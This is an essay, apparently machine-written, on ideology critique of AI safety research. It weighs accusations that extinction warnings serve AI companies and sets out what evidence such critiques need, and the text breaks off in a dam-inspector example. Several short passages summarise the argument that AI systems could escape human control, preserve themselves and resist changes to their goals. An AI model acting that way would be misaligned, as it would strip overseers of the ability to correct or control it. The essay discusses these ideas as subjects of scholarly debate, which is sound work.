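# Ideology critique of AI safety research and the evidence it needs

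## What is ideology critique, and why is it aimed at AI safety research?

Ideology critique is the attempt to show that a belief or way of framing an issue misleads the people who hold it and persists because it supports some social arrangement. It grew out of nineteenth-century socialism, and its early targets were philosophy, religion, law and economics. In recent years critics have applied it to AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The dispute is mostly about research on catastrophes, such as AI systems escaping human control or causing human extinction. Critics on the left tend to suspect the companies and fortunes behind the warnings, while critics on the right more often suspect a political programme or a doomsday creed. Both groups argue that the warnings are prominent for reasons other than the evidence.

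In its simplest form, the accusation is an interest diagnosis, a claim that people hold or promote a view because it serves an interest and not because of the evidence for it. An interest diagnosis can be made of a single car salesman, but ideology critique requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), the critic must show a failing that is widespread in a society or group and comes from its members' shared social situation.

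### Two senses of "ideology"

The French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy introduced the word "ideology" in the years after the French Revolution to name a science of ideas, which he hoped would cure people of errors caused by their desires. Napoleon, who found Destutt de Tracy's circle politically troublesome, turned the word into a term of abuse. It has had two uses ever since. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, distinguish a descriptive use, which helps explain political behavior, from an evaluative and usually hostile one.

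In the descriptive or neutral sense, an ideology is any political outlook, such as liberalism, conservatism or socialism, and calling it an ideology is not a criticism. McGrath (2025), in *The Insidious Ambiguity of “Ideology”*, cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who defined an ideology as a system of ideas about how a society distributes political and social values, held by a significant group. In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs or a way of framing things that misleads its holders and persists because it supports a social arrangement.

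McGrath complains that everyday speech has blended the neutral and accusatory senses of "ideological", so that all thinking counts as ideological and the accusation no longer singles anyone out. This confusion damages arguments about AI. It is fairly easy to show that many AI safety researchers share an outlook, with favourite books and common assumptions about the future. That makes them ideological in the neutral sense, as trade unionists and economists are. A critic who then uses the word as an accusation has not yet proved the accusation.

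There is also a conservative tradition of criticism, which McGrath traces from Napoleon through John Adams to Hannah Arendt and Russell Kirk. These critics see ideology as abstract theory turned into zealotry. In their view, its followers explain everything by one factor, regard dissenters as ignorant, and expect the world to change completely and soon. People who call AI safety an apocalyptic faith draw on this tradition, knowingly or not. They are accusing the field of dogmatism, and that charge can be true even if nobody profits financially.

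The critical sense of "ideology" that matters most here comes from Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of 1846, they argued against German philosophers who believed that the criticism of ideas moved history. They proposed to explain "the formation of ideas from material practice", meaning from the way people produce what they live on and the relations they form in doing so. In a passage that McGrath quotes, they compared ideology to a camera obscura, a darkened box in which a small opening casts an upside-down picture of the scene outside. They thought ideology makes ideas look like the cause of economic life rather than its effect, and that people's way of life produces this inversion as naturally as the eye inverts the image on the retina. They added that the prevailing ideas of any age are those of its ruling class. Later Marxists built on that remark,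 and "ideology" came to mean chiefly a belief system that makes the existing order look natural or good.

The phrase "false consciousness", now almost a synonym for ideology in the critical sense, comes from a letter that Engels wrote to the socialist writer Franz Mehring ten years after Marx's death. Marx did not use the phrase himself. *Engels to Franz Mehring* explains that an ideological thinker does think consciously, but "the real motives impelling him remain unknown to him". He supposes that his ideas come from pure thought, his own or his predecessors', and looks no further. Engels added that if the thinker knew his real motives, the process would not be ideological at all. As McGrath points out, the content of such thinking may be perfectly true even though the thinker is wrong about where it came from.

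Later Marxists used the phrase differently. They argued that exploited workers put up with their exploitation because they had absorbed beliefs that worked against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this explanation, because often the only evidence for the workers' false beliefs is that they do not revolt, which is what the beliefs were meant to explain. Fear, uncertainty and the risks of acting alone would explain it just as well. According to the encyclopedia, there is better evidence that the powerful deceive themselves, since their dependants flatter them and keep bad news from them.

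Critics usually charge that AI safety researchers, who are not an exploited class, believe something convenient to themselves or their patrons. The doubts about duped workers therefore do not apply directly, but the warning about circular argument does. If critics use hidden interests to explain why warnings of catastrophe are so prominent, they cannot also use that prominence to prove the hidden interests exist.

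### Geuss's three kinds of criticism

The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), distinguished three ways to criticise an ideology: for its epistemic flaws (flaws in how people come to believe it and what supports it), for its function and for its origin. Buchanan and Levinson use his scheme to sort the field. To see how the three differ, suppose that the staff of a consulting firm believe that anyone who works hard enough there will be promoted.

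An epistemic critique looks at how the staff came to believe that hard work leads to promotion. New recruits hear it from the partners, all of whom worked hard and rose. Others worked just as hard, did not rise and left, but nobody at the firm takes them into account. The recruits would hear the same stories even if promotion depended mostly on luck or family connections, so their evidence is poor whether or not the belief is true.

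A functional critique examines the belief's effects. Staff who accept it work unpaid evenings, and when the firm passes them over, they blame themselves rather than the firm. Management seldom has to explain its decisions. According to Buchanan and Levinson, functional critics usually also claim that the belief exists *because* it has these effects. At the firm, this might mean that partners promote people who repeat the belief and push out those who mock it. This causal claim is much stronger than the observation that the belief suits management, and it needs its own evidence.

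A genetic critique looks at where the belief came from. Perhaps an advertising agency invented it for a recruitment brochure thirty years ago, or perhaps a partner clings to it because it lets her think she earned her office. The genetic critic expects that learning this history would give staff good reason to drop the belief. But what the brochure said may be true. Treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false is called the genetic fallacy.

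One of the three critiques can fail while another still holds. If the firm opened its records and they showed that hard workers do rise, including those everyone had forgotten, the belief would have good evidence behind it and the story about the brochure would matter much less. The functional critique could still hold in part, because a true belief may keep people quiet about unpaid evenings, but it would no longer be a reason to think the belief false.

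### The field under suspicion

AI safety research centres on the worry that people may build machines more capable than themselves and fail to control them. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) outlines the argument. A machine could in principle far surpass humans in the mental abilities that matter for gaining power, and such a machine may not be far off. Unless its makers take care that its goals fit human values, it may pursue other goals at human expense. Häggström explains that two further ideas support the argument. The first is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine may not be benevolent. The second is that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Fitting an AI system's goals to human values is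 called alignment. The danger is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Day to day, AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and for deception, study their inner workings, build systems to monitor them, and draft rules for companies and governments. The field is small compared with the industry it studies. A rough estimate for 2025 is 600 people in full-time technical work and another 500 in policy and other non-technical work.

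Some AI safety researchers work on safety teams at large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in university groups, or at government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute. The government institutes also pay for outside research.

Funding is the main reason critics explain the field's views by the interests they serve. Companies pay their own safety teams, and much of the remaining money comes from a few donors whose wealth is tied to technology and often to AI itself. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple's foundation gave $30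 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, along with Moskovitz, as a funder of research into whether advanced systems could threaten humanity.

Newer funding is tied even more closely to the companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes the foundation's plan to give at least $1 billion that year to several causes, including model safety. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Public funding can also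 include company money. The UK institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for independent research, includes $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence which projects the fund selects.

People inside the field discuss this openly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the AI companies lost most of their value, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to such a crash. It is not obvious which beliefs this exposure should encourage. A donor whose wealth depends on the price of AI shares gains if the public thinks the technology is immensely powerful, but loses if the public thinks it is so dangerous that governments halt it.

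### How safety came to be contrasted with ethics

Worry about machines that escape control is as old as the field of AI. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to the early years of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication. Wang quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the "dominance of the machine". A separate body of work, usually called AI ethics, developed around systems already in use. Its subjects include biased algorithms, privacy, deepfakes, copyright and the energy that AI consumes.

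For some time, writers described the difference between AI ethics and AI safety as a division of labour between near-term and long-term problems. Häggström wants to retire those labels because many experts now expect the supposedly long-term problems within years. The two camps had fallen out by November 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience that they despised each other. Until a few months earlier, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing.

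The quarrel became public in the spring of 2023, after two widely reported open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, dismissed existential risk as a ghost story. Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. He says he is on the safety side himself, and his evidence is a reading of the literature, not a count.

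The split carried over into policy. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. Under the Blueprint, a system was safe if its ordinary use did not discriminate or cause other unintended harm. Under the bill, safety meant chiefly that a model would not help cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a model could meet either definition without meeting the other.

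Out of this quarrel, and out of later ones with the political right, came five accusations against the warnings of catastrophe:

- They sell products, because a company that calls its own model dangerous is also telling customers how powerful it is.
- They help large companies to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or the regulator and turns them to its own advantage.
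- They distract the public and lawmakers from harms that AI is already doing.
- They serve a political camp, which may be progressives who want a hand on the technology or hawks who want to outrun China, depending on the critic.
- They express the worldview of a small subculture with roots in transhumanism and effective altruism, a claim best known under the acronym TESCREAL.

Häggström directs a similar suspicion at AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk. He argues that they seldom give reasons and that the reasons they do give are weak, and he concludes that one should look for a psychological explanation of their view. This diagnosis depends on his prior judgement that their arguments fail, so a reader who finds those arguments stronger than he does does not need a psychological explanation.

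### A lie, a bent belief and a selective framing

Each of the five accusations can mean several things, and critics often switch between these meanings. In the consulting firm example, one partner lies to recruits. He tells them that hard work leads to promotion, though he knows it doesn't, to keep them working. Another partner says the same and believes it, but her interest has distorted her belief. She would have noticed the counterexamples long ago if the belief had been less comfortable. The personnel department uses selective framing. It publishes accurate figures on the long hours of everyone who was promoted but none on those who left, which still gives recruits the wrong idea. A framing is a choice of which questions, harms and remedies count as the subject, and it can mislead even when every statement made within it is true.

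A lie is not ideology in Engels's sense, because the liar knows his own motives. Yet critics of AI safety often begin with the language of ideology and end with an accusation of fraud. Häggström's survey of the charge that talk of extinction is a distraction includes both kinds of complaint. Some critics say that such talk crowds out other concerns, which is a claim about its effect. Others suggest that people raise the subject on purpose to divert attention, which is a claim about their intent. Wang writes that terms such as "catastrophic risk" support ideas of safety that mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. "Serve" could mean that the speakers intend the benefit, that the idea persists because of the benefit, or merely that somebody benefits. Wang gives the example of export controls on computer chips, a move in the rivalry with China that comes to be seen as a safety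 measure. This example supports the last and mildest reading and leaves the speakers' motives open.

What counts as evidence depends on which of the three a critic means. To show that company leaders lie about the danger, a critic needs evidence that what the leaders say in public differs from what they say or do in private. Internal messages mocking the warnings would be strong evidence of this. If the leaders had instead written about the same fears in private notes for years, that would count strongly against the charge and nearly settle the matter.

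Those notes would not show that the same people's interests had left their beliefs unbiased, because people whose interests have biased their beliefs are sincere. The test for this bias is whether they would believe something else if their interests were different and the evidence the same. Applying it means comparing researchers who own shares with researchers who do not, or what someone thought before the money arrived with what they thought after. Dates can matter a good deal. Tuna and Moskovitz first gave money to reduce AI risk about ten years ago, and Tuna told Forbes India that they backed OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that such companies would make money. If so, profits from AI did not create their concern, though profits may have influenced what they chose to support afterwards.

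A framing can be selective even if every statement in it is true, so checking the statements one by one won't expose the problem, and neither will private notes or dates. The critic has to show what the framing leaves out and what people wrongly conclude as a result. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, asked whether explicit deepfakes are not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. She was disputing what the summit should have been about, without denying that a superintelligent machine might be dangerous, so proof that everyone in the hall was sincere would not have answered her.

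A fact can therefore count strongly against one version of an accusation and not at all against another. In early 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million by that November, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. The move makes it harder to argue that the hope of private gain from those shares biases their judgement. It doesn't address a complaint about framing, because the couple's money still influences which AI questions researchers can afford to study.

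## What must be shown before a belief can be called ideological?

Anyone who calls a belief ideological in the critical sense is offering an explanation of why it persists, and that explanation may be wrong. Marxist philosophers and their opponents debated such explanations in the 1970s and 1980s. Their subject was capitalism, but most of what they worked out applies to AI safety research with little change.

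### Why a benefit is not enough

A functional explanation explains why something exists or persists by the effects it has. The philosopher Matteo Bianchin, in *Ideology, Critique, and Social Structures*, writes out its form in two lines, where x can be a belief or a practice and y is one of its effects:

- x causes y;
- x exists, persists or spreads because it causes y.

The usual example is the heart. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive long enough to breed. A heart also makes a thumping sound, which is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but that benefit doesn't explain why hearts exist.

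Much of the evidence that critics bring against AI safety research shows that someone benefits from it. They point out, for example, that a company gets attention by warning about its own model, or that a licensing rule justified by safety would burden small rivals more than large ones. Even if every such report is right, the warnings might continue unchanged if companies stopped liking their effects. In the same way, forecasts of rain help sell umbrellas, but forecasters would still predict rain if nobody made umbrellas.

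To be ideological, a belief must help to sustain a social order, and that help must explain why people hold it. Having political effects or political causes is not enough. The philosopher Michael Rosen gives an example of each in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*. People once believed that comets foretold misfortune, and this belief had large political consequences. A stingy government may help to cause false beliefs about the cattle disease BSE by leaving scientists ignorant about it. Rosen says that neither fact makes a belief ideological.

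### Does the critic need a mechanism?

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster thought that Marxists seldom justified their explanations. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he found that Marxist writing on education, bureaucracy and much else tacitly assumed that every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and survives for that reason. He objected that societies can also produce patterns that destroy them. He also noticed that writers protected the assumption from counterexamples by changing the period under discussion. If a government acts against the interests of capitalists this year, the writer says it is protecting those interests in the long run. A critic of AI safety could similarly claim that a safety law that costs large companies money will eventually entrench them. Perhaps it will, but the critic has to name the period before looking at the results, or no result could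 count against the claim.

Elster demanded a feedback mechanism, a chain of events by which the effects of a belief or practice keep it going. Biologists have one in natural selection. Social scientists have no single equivalent, so they have to find the chain in each case. Competition sometimes provides such a chain. Suppose a baker prices his bread by a rule of thumb he learned from his father and never examined. The rule happens to suit the local market, so he prospers and opens more shops that use it, while bakers with worse rules go out of business. The rule spreads because it is profitable, although nobody chose it for that reason. Elster thought such cases were rare in social life. Where somebody does intend the benefit, he saw no need for a functional explanation, because the person's plan already explains what happened. To meet his standard, a critic would have to show who gained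 from the belief and how their gain led people to keep repeating it.

G. A. Cohen, whose 1978 book defended Marx's theory of history, agreed that there must be a mechanism but denied that anyone has to know it before offering the explanation. In a 1980 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that naturalists explained the features of animals by their usefulness before Darwin discovered how usefulness could have shaped them. Darwin's discovery vindicated those explanations. Cohen thought Marx's explanations were incomplete in the same way, but not therefore unscientific. Peter Singer, whose review had provoked the letter, replied that a Darwinian need not mention what long necks are for, only how differences in neck length affected the survival and breeding of earlier giraffes.

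If a critic can't identify the mechanism behind a functional explanation, support for it has to come from a pattern across many cases. A critic following Cohen would compare industries in which large firms would gain if the public feared a catastrophe with industries in which they would lose. If warnings of catastrophe regularly took hold in the first group and died out in the second, the critic would have some support for a functional explanation.

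Elster answered that a common cause can produce such a pattern. Rapid progress in AI could make a few companies rich and also frighten people. Warnings and corporate power would then rise together without either sustaining the other, and a critic could discover this only by tracing the causal steps between them. This is a serious problem for critics of AI safety research, because there is only one AI industry and it is young. Comparisons with nuclear power or chemicals may be suggestive, but those industries differ from AI in many ways, so a critic will probably have to find the causal chain that Elster asked for.

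### Does the arrangement need the belief?

A functional explanation also assumes that the belief helps sustain the arrangement. Rosen sees no good evidence that whole societies generally produce the beliefs they need to survive, and he thinks theorists of ideology tend to assume it. They infer from the members' acceptance of an oppressive society that the members are deluded, and then that the society deluded them. Rosen finds both inferences dubious. He compares the members to the hostages of a lone gunman, who obey him without believing anything false. They know that together they could overpower him, but they cannot find a way to act at the same moment.

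Rosen would accept functional explanations, in which a society maintains itself, if they were good and a plainer account could not match them. So the critic needs evidence that fits deluded people better than people who are merely stuck. Allen Buchanan (2024), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, argues that some people never face the hostages' problem. A woman who thinks her low rank is natural never considers revolt, so she never weighs its risks. Asking her would distinguish her from the hostages, who know that they are hostages. John Protevi (2016), in *Stanley on Ideology*, adds that rule by force depends on police, soldiers and overseers, at least some of whom must believe in what they enforce. *Ideology vs. Collective Action* finds that no general argument has ruled out either explanation and recommends investigating each case empirically.

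The same two explanations are possible for AI companies. Some of their leaders say that AI could cause human extinction, yet they build it anyway. A critic may attribute this to a convenient belief, such as that a responsible company has to stay ahead. Alternatively, each company may want everyone to slow down but fear being the only one that does. Offering them an enforceable agreement to slow down together would help distinguish the two explanations. Companies held back only by that fear should welcome it, whereas companies whose leaders had convinced themselves that they should race would look for reasons to refuse.

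Rosen's doubt also applies to the accusation that warnings of extinction protect large AI companies. These companies already have capital, chips and customers. If those are enough to keep them dominant, their position does not depend on the warnings, and the first premise of the critic's explanation is false.

### Bianchin's three conditions

Bianchin tries to keep ideology critique while meeting demands of this kind. On his account a belief is ideological only if it meets three conditions together:

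- It has the function of supporting a social practice or institution, meaning that it supports the practice and persists because it does.
- It comes from a systematically distorted process of belief formation.
- Whatever triggers the distortion traces back to the practice that the belief supports.

Bianchin's conditions correspond to Geuss's functional, epistemic and genetic critiques, but Bianchin requires all three and ties them to the same practice. The belief at the consulting firm, that hard work leads to promotion, meets all three conditions. It suits the way the firm runs, and partners promote people who repeat it. Recruits form it from a skewed sample, and the firm's promotion system causes the skew by driving out the people it passes over. If the recruits had instead picked up the belief from a film they all loved as teenagers, it would be just as badly founded and just as useful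 to the partners, but the firm would not have contributed to the error, and Bianchin would not call the belief ideological.

Bianchin's *Explaining Ideology* borrows a distinction between triggering and structuring causes to explain how a practice could distort people's thinking. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring. The wiring is the structuring cause, the reason that pressing the button rings a bell rather than turning on a light. In Bianchin's account, the mental faults behind ideology are ordinary ones that everyone commits now and then, such as wishful thinking. A social position acts like the wiring, making the same fault occur often, in many people at once, and making it hard to correct. He offers this as a conjecture and thinks ordinary social science can establish whether a particular set of beliefs fits it.

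Psychologists know of many biases that could lead people to overrate a vivid catastrophe, and of others that could lead people to dismiss one. Because everyone has these biases, critics of AI safety research can't show that a belief is ideological just by pointing them out. They must show that something about the AI industry triggers these biases more often, or makes them harder to correct, in people who work for it, are funded by it or listen to its spokespeople.

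Bianchin also expects an ideological belief to weaken when the arrangement behind it gets into trouble. A crash in the value of AI companies would therefore be an imperfect test of whether worry about AI is ideological. The crash might also be evidence that the technology is less powerful than people had thought, which would be a good reason to worry less.

### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

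Petri Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that a causal explanation should answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?" and name the mechanism that made the difference. In the dispute over AI safety, critics often treat different questions of this form as one. Why a researcher fears extinction rather than dismissing the risk is a different question from why newspapers quote frightened researchers rather than calm ones, and an interest could explain one but be irrelevant to the other.

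Motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes bias how they weigh evidence, is an answer to the question about the researcher. If a researcher reasoned this way, her estimate of the danger would change when she received company shares and drift back after she sold them. She would also find fault with arguments that threatened her stake and accept weaker ones that supported it.

Amia Srinivasan (2016), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, questions whether this mechanism is needed as often as people suppose. She suggests that social elites may have little contrary evidence to resist, because their daily experience confirms what they already think. An engineer who spends every day watching models improve could be in a similar position. Selling her shares would then make no difference, but a year spent watching other people try to use the models in a hospital or tax office might change her views a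 good deal.

An organisation can change what its staff believe by hiring people who already hold the view that is useful to it and turning others away. In the application files, opinions would then predict who got the job among equally able candidates, and new staff would agree with their colleagues on the first day. If they came to agree only after a year or two, the cause would be something that happens at work.

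Selective funding works on projects in much the same way. A critic could detect it by comparing the proposals a funder received with the ones it paid for, or by looking for a change in researchers' topics soon after a large funder arrived or left. But showing that a funder prefers a subject is not enough to support a functional explanation. A donor who funds research on extinction because he fears extinction is choosing the subject for its own sake, even if the results please a company. The critic needs to show that the benefit to companies affects the choice. One sign would be that, among equally good proposals about extinction, the donor picks those that companies find acceptable over those that argue for shutting the companies down.

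Selective publicity changes only what outsiders hear. Journalists, lobbyists and press officers repeat some researchers' views and ignore the rest. If this were happening, a survey of the whole field would find a wider range of opinion than newspaper readers would expect, and the best-known researchers would differ from their colleagues in ways that suited AI companies.

When employers, funders or journalists do the selecting, every researcher involved may be reasoning well. The resulting beliefs can still be ideological on Bianchin's account, which requires distorted belief formation, because the distortion can occur in the audience. A legislator who hears from ten experts selected this way and takes them for a fair sample of the field is making the same mistake as the consulting firm's recruits.

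An idea can reach people without convincing them, however. Brian Kogelmann, in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, calls it a serious flaw to explain the spread of a ruling class's ideas by that class's control of schools, churches and news agencies, as is commonly done. Rosen similarly finds it easy to see why people who gain from an arrangement think well of it, but puzzling that those who lose by it agree. A critic who shows that AI companies pay for conferences and think tanks therefore still has to show that these lead people to believe something they would otherwise have doubted.

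### One accusation, taken apart

The accusation that *extinction warnings persist because they protect large AI companies* combines several claims, and a critic has to define its terms before testing any of them. "Extinction warnings" could mean speeches by company heads or papers by academics. Here it means public statements, by anyone, that advanced AI could cause human extinction. "Protect" could mean that the warnings win customers, fend off laws or burden rivals. Here it means that they lead to rules that favour the largest companies. "Persist" needs a stated period, for the reason Elster gave, and a comparison, such as the attention that other warnings about AI receive over the same years.

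| Claim | What we should observe if it is true | What we should observe if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect:** the warnings lead to rules that favour the largest companies. | Lawmakers who act on the warnings pass rules that weigh most heavily on small firms, and the largest firms gain ground afterwards. | The rules weigh most heavily on the largest firms, or lawmakers who ignore the warnings pass the same rules. |
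| **Feedback:** the warnings persist because they have this effect. | Warnings that help large companies get more money and airtime than equally well-argued warnings that threaten them. Support falls when the rules stop helping. | Calls to halt development do as well as calls for licences. The warnings stay as common when the rules stop helping. |
| **Mechanism:** a particular channel, such as selective funding, carries the benefit back to the warnings. | Funding records show a preference for helpful warnings, and the money arrives before those warnings spread. | Records show no such preference, or the warnings spread first and the money follows. |
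| **Distortion:** people accept the warnings through biased reasoning or from a skewed sample of opinion. | They worry more after bad news but no less after good news, or they have heard only one side. | They change their estimates in both directions and can state the best opposing arguments. |
| **Source of the distortion:** the AI industry triggers it. | The fault is worse in people who depend on the industry or get their information from it, and it fades when they stop. | The fault is just as bad in people who have no connection with the industry. |

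Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the claim about effect is true and the claim about feedback is false, the companies are exploiting a fear that would exist without them. That would give legislators good reason to write the rules differently, but it would not show that the fear is ideological. If feedback is real but the people who accept the warnings have reasoned well from a fair sample, their belief would not be ideological on Bianchin's account either. Even establishing every claim in the table would not show that extinction is unlikely.

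Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning came long before there were large AI companies to protect, so the companies did not invent the worry. But this early origin does not explain why the worry is so prominent now, because a belief can begin for one reason and persist for another.

The same table, reworded, would also work for the opposite accusation, that people dismiss the danger of extinction because doing so keeps regulators away from the industry.

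### If ideology lies in practices

In *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, Sally Haslanger (2017) thinks philosophers pay too much attention to what people believe. Her subject is racism in the United States, which the philosopher Tommie Shelby had described as a set of misleading beliefs and attitudes that help keep an unjust order going. Haslanger agrees that ideology misguides people and sustains injustice, but she locates it chiefly in social practices and in the shared meanings that allow people to take part in them. These meanings are the words, categories and habits of attention that people learn as they grow up or enter a profession.

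One of her reasons is that people with quite different beliefs can keep up the same practice. An elite may organise a society around an explicit doctrine while everyone else goes along for their own reasons. The justification for a practice can also change over the years while people's behaviour hardly changes. Nor does disagreement prove that people are free from ideology. If one person calls a woman's conduct chaste and another denies it, both are judging her by a standard that neither has questioned.

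She also argues that practices give people their reasons. Someone who has promised to drive a friend to the airport does not weigh the promise against his tiredness, and if he does, he has not quite understood promising. People who are fluent in a practice mostly act without deliberating, so arguing with them about their beliefs may not change much. Bianchin, by contrast, treats beliefs as primary, and the practices and institutions that ideology has shaped as its products.

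Haslanger's view changes where a critic of AI safety research would look for evidence. Suppose that a government safety institute records incidents on a form with boxes for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for people who lost their welfare benefits because of an algorithm's mistake. The official who fills in the form may care a great deal about those people, but she has nowhere to record them, so the institute's annual figures include none. Neither a survey of her beliefs nor a list of her investments would reveal the problem. The critic would have to compare the institute's records with what has happened to people, then see what changes when the missing box is added. If the institute began to investigate benefit errors while its staff's opinions stayed the same, that would support Haslanger's kind of explanation. If staff used the new box but nobody acted on the reports,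 something other than the form was sustaining the practice.

This approach spares the critic from proving that anyone's beliefs are false or biased. But on Haslanger's account a practice is ideological only if it produces or sustains injustice, so the critic has to do more than show that a field studies one danger and leaves another to someone else. The critic also has to say who suffers an injustice as a result, and defend that as a moral judgement. Haslanger also keeps the idea that ideologies function to sustain unjust relations, which brings back Elster's demand for a mechanism. If the institute keeps using its old form year after year, companies may have lobbied to keep it, or the staff may have inherited it and never found the time to write another.

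## How does such a diagnosis differ from ordinary disagreement about evidence?

In an ordinary disagreement about evidence, each side tells the other what it has overlooked or misread. A critic who offers an interest diagnosis instead explains why the other side holds its belief. Even if the critic shows that the belief persists because it serves an industry, this does not yet give the people who hold it a reason to think it is false. There are good reasons to offer such a diagnosis, but they are narrower than many critics of AI safety research assume.

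### Explaining an error before finding one

Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and German scientists were among the first to link smoking with cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry quickly brought this up. The industry was right about the history, but that history was not evidence about whether smoke damages lungs. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) uses the episode to illustrate the genetic fallacy.

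C. S. Lewis named a closely related habit "Bulverism", in an essay that SuperSummary's *God in the Dock* dates to 1944. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis invents a boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who at five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother tells his father that he says so only because he is a man. As A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells the story, the boy realises that he can skip refutation, assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain his error. Lewis did not object to psychological explanations of an error, but his rule was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong".

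A critic of AI safety breaks Lewis's rule if he says that a researcher fears AI because she read too much science fiction as a girl, without first finding a mistake in her reasons. The researcher breaks it too if she simply replies that he dismisses the danger because he can't bear to think about it. Häggström at least followed Lewis's order, since he judged AI ethicists' arguments weak before he looked for a psychological explanation of their views.

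But the rule is too strict for some everyday situations. Mr Bulver's claim about triangles has a proof, and his motives make no difference to anyone who can follow it. A patient whose surgeon recommends an operation usually can't check the recommendation that way. He may reasonably ask whether the surgeon earns a fee for each operation, even though nobody has shown that this one is unnecessary, because he is deciding how far to rely on the surgeon's word. He would commit the genetic fallacy only if he concluded from the fee that he was well.

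### What a debunking argument can do

People often treat someone's belief in a claim as evidence for it. In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A reader may reason that so many scientists would hardly have signed if there were nothing to worry about. The philosopher Kevin Klement discusses such arguments in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* They infer that a belief is likely true because its truth best explains why people hold it, and he points out that other facts about the belief's origin can refute them. So a critic who says that the scientists signed for some other reason is making a relevant reply, because the reader's argument depends on why they signed.

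A debunking argument is more ambitious. It concludes that people are not justified in holding a belief, and it needs all of these premises:

- They hold the belief because of a particular process, such as wishful thinking or loyalty to an employer.
- That process would have led them to the belief whether or not it was true.
- They have no independent evidence strong enough to justify it.

Suppose a woman believes it is 20 degrees outside because the thermometer on her balcony reads 20. A neighbour then tells her that the needle stuck at 20 last winter. She has lost her reason for that belief, but she has not learned that it is colder or warmer. If she has also just seen the temperature on the evening news, the stuck needle hardly matters.

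A safety researcher can reject any premise of a debunking argument. She might show that she feared AI long before anyone paid her to study it, so her salary didn't cause the fear. Or she might argue that the interest behind her belief favours accuracy. Jost and Jost (2023), in *Moral Realism and the Search for Ideological Truth*, discuss the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks analysing ideology aims to unmask "nonepistemic" interests, meaning interests in something other than truth and good reasons. Railton adds that true beliefs often serve these interests better than false ones. A flood insurer wants profits, for example, and makes them by estimating floods correctly. An AI company that loses customers whenever its model misbehaves has a commercial reason to learn how models misbehave, though it may also have a reason to keep quiet about what it learns.

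A researcher whose fear of AI is dismissed as ideological can usually answer best with independent evidence. If she can point to experiments or arguments that support her fear, a critic who wants to call it unjustified has to show what is wrong with them, just as in an ordinary disagreement. A debunking argument also applies only to the people whose belief it explains. Even if one succeeded against the head of an AI company, it would not apply to a retired professor who came to the same view by reading published papers.

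### How much an interested warning is worth

An invented example shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. Of 1,000 dams, 100 have a dangerous crack, so the chance that any particular dam is cracked is 10 percent before inspection. An inspector with no stake in the answer warns the public about 80 of the cracked dams and, mistakenly, about 90 of the 900 sound ones. His warning is therefore eight times as likely if a dam is cracked (80 percent) as if it is sound (10 percent). Of his 170 warnings, 80 are correct, so anyone who hears one should put the chance of a crack at about 47 percent.

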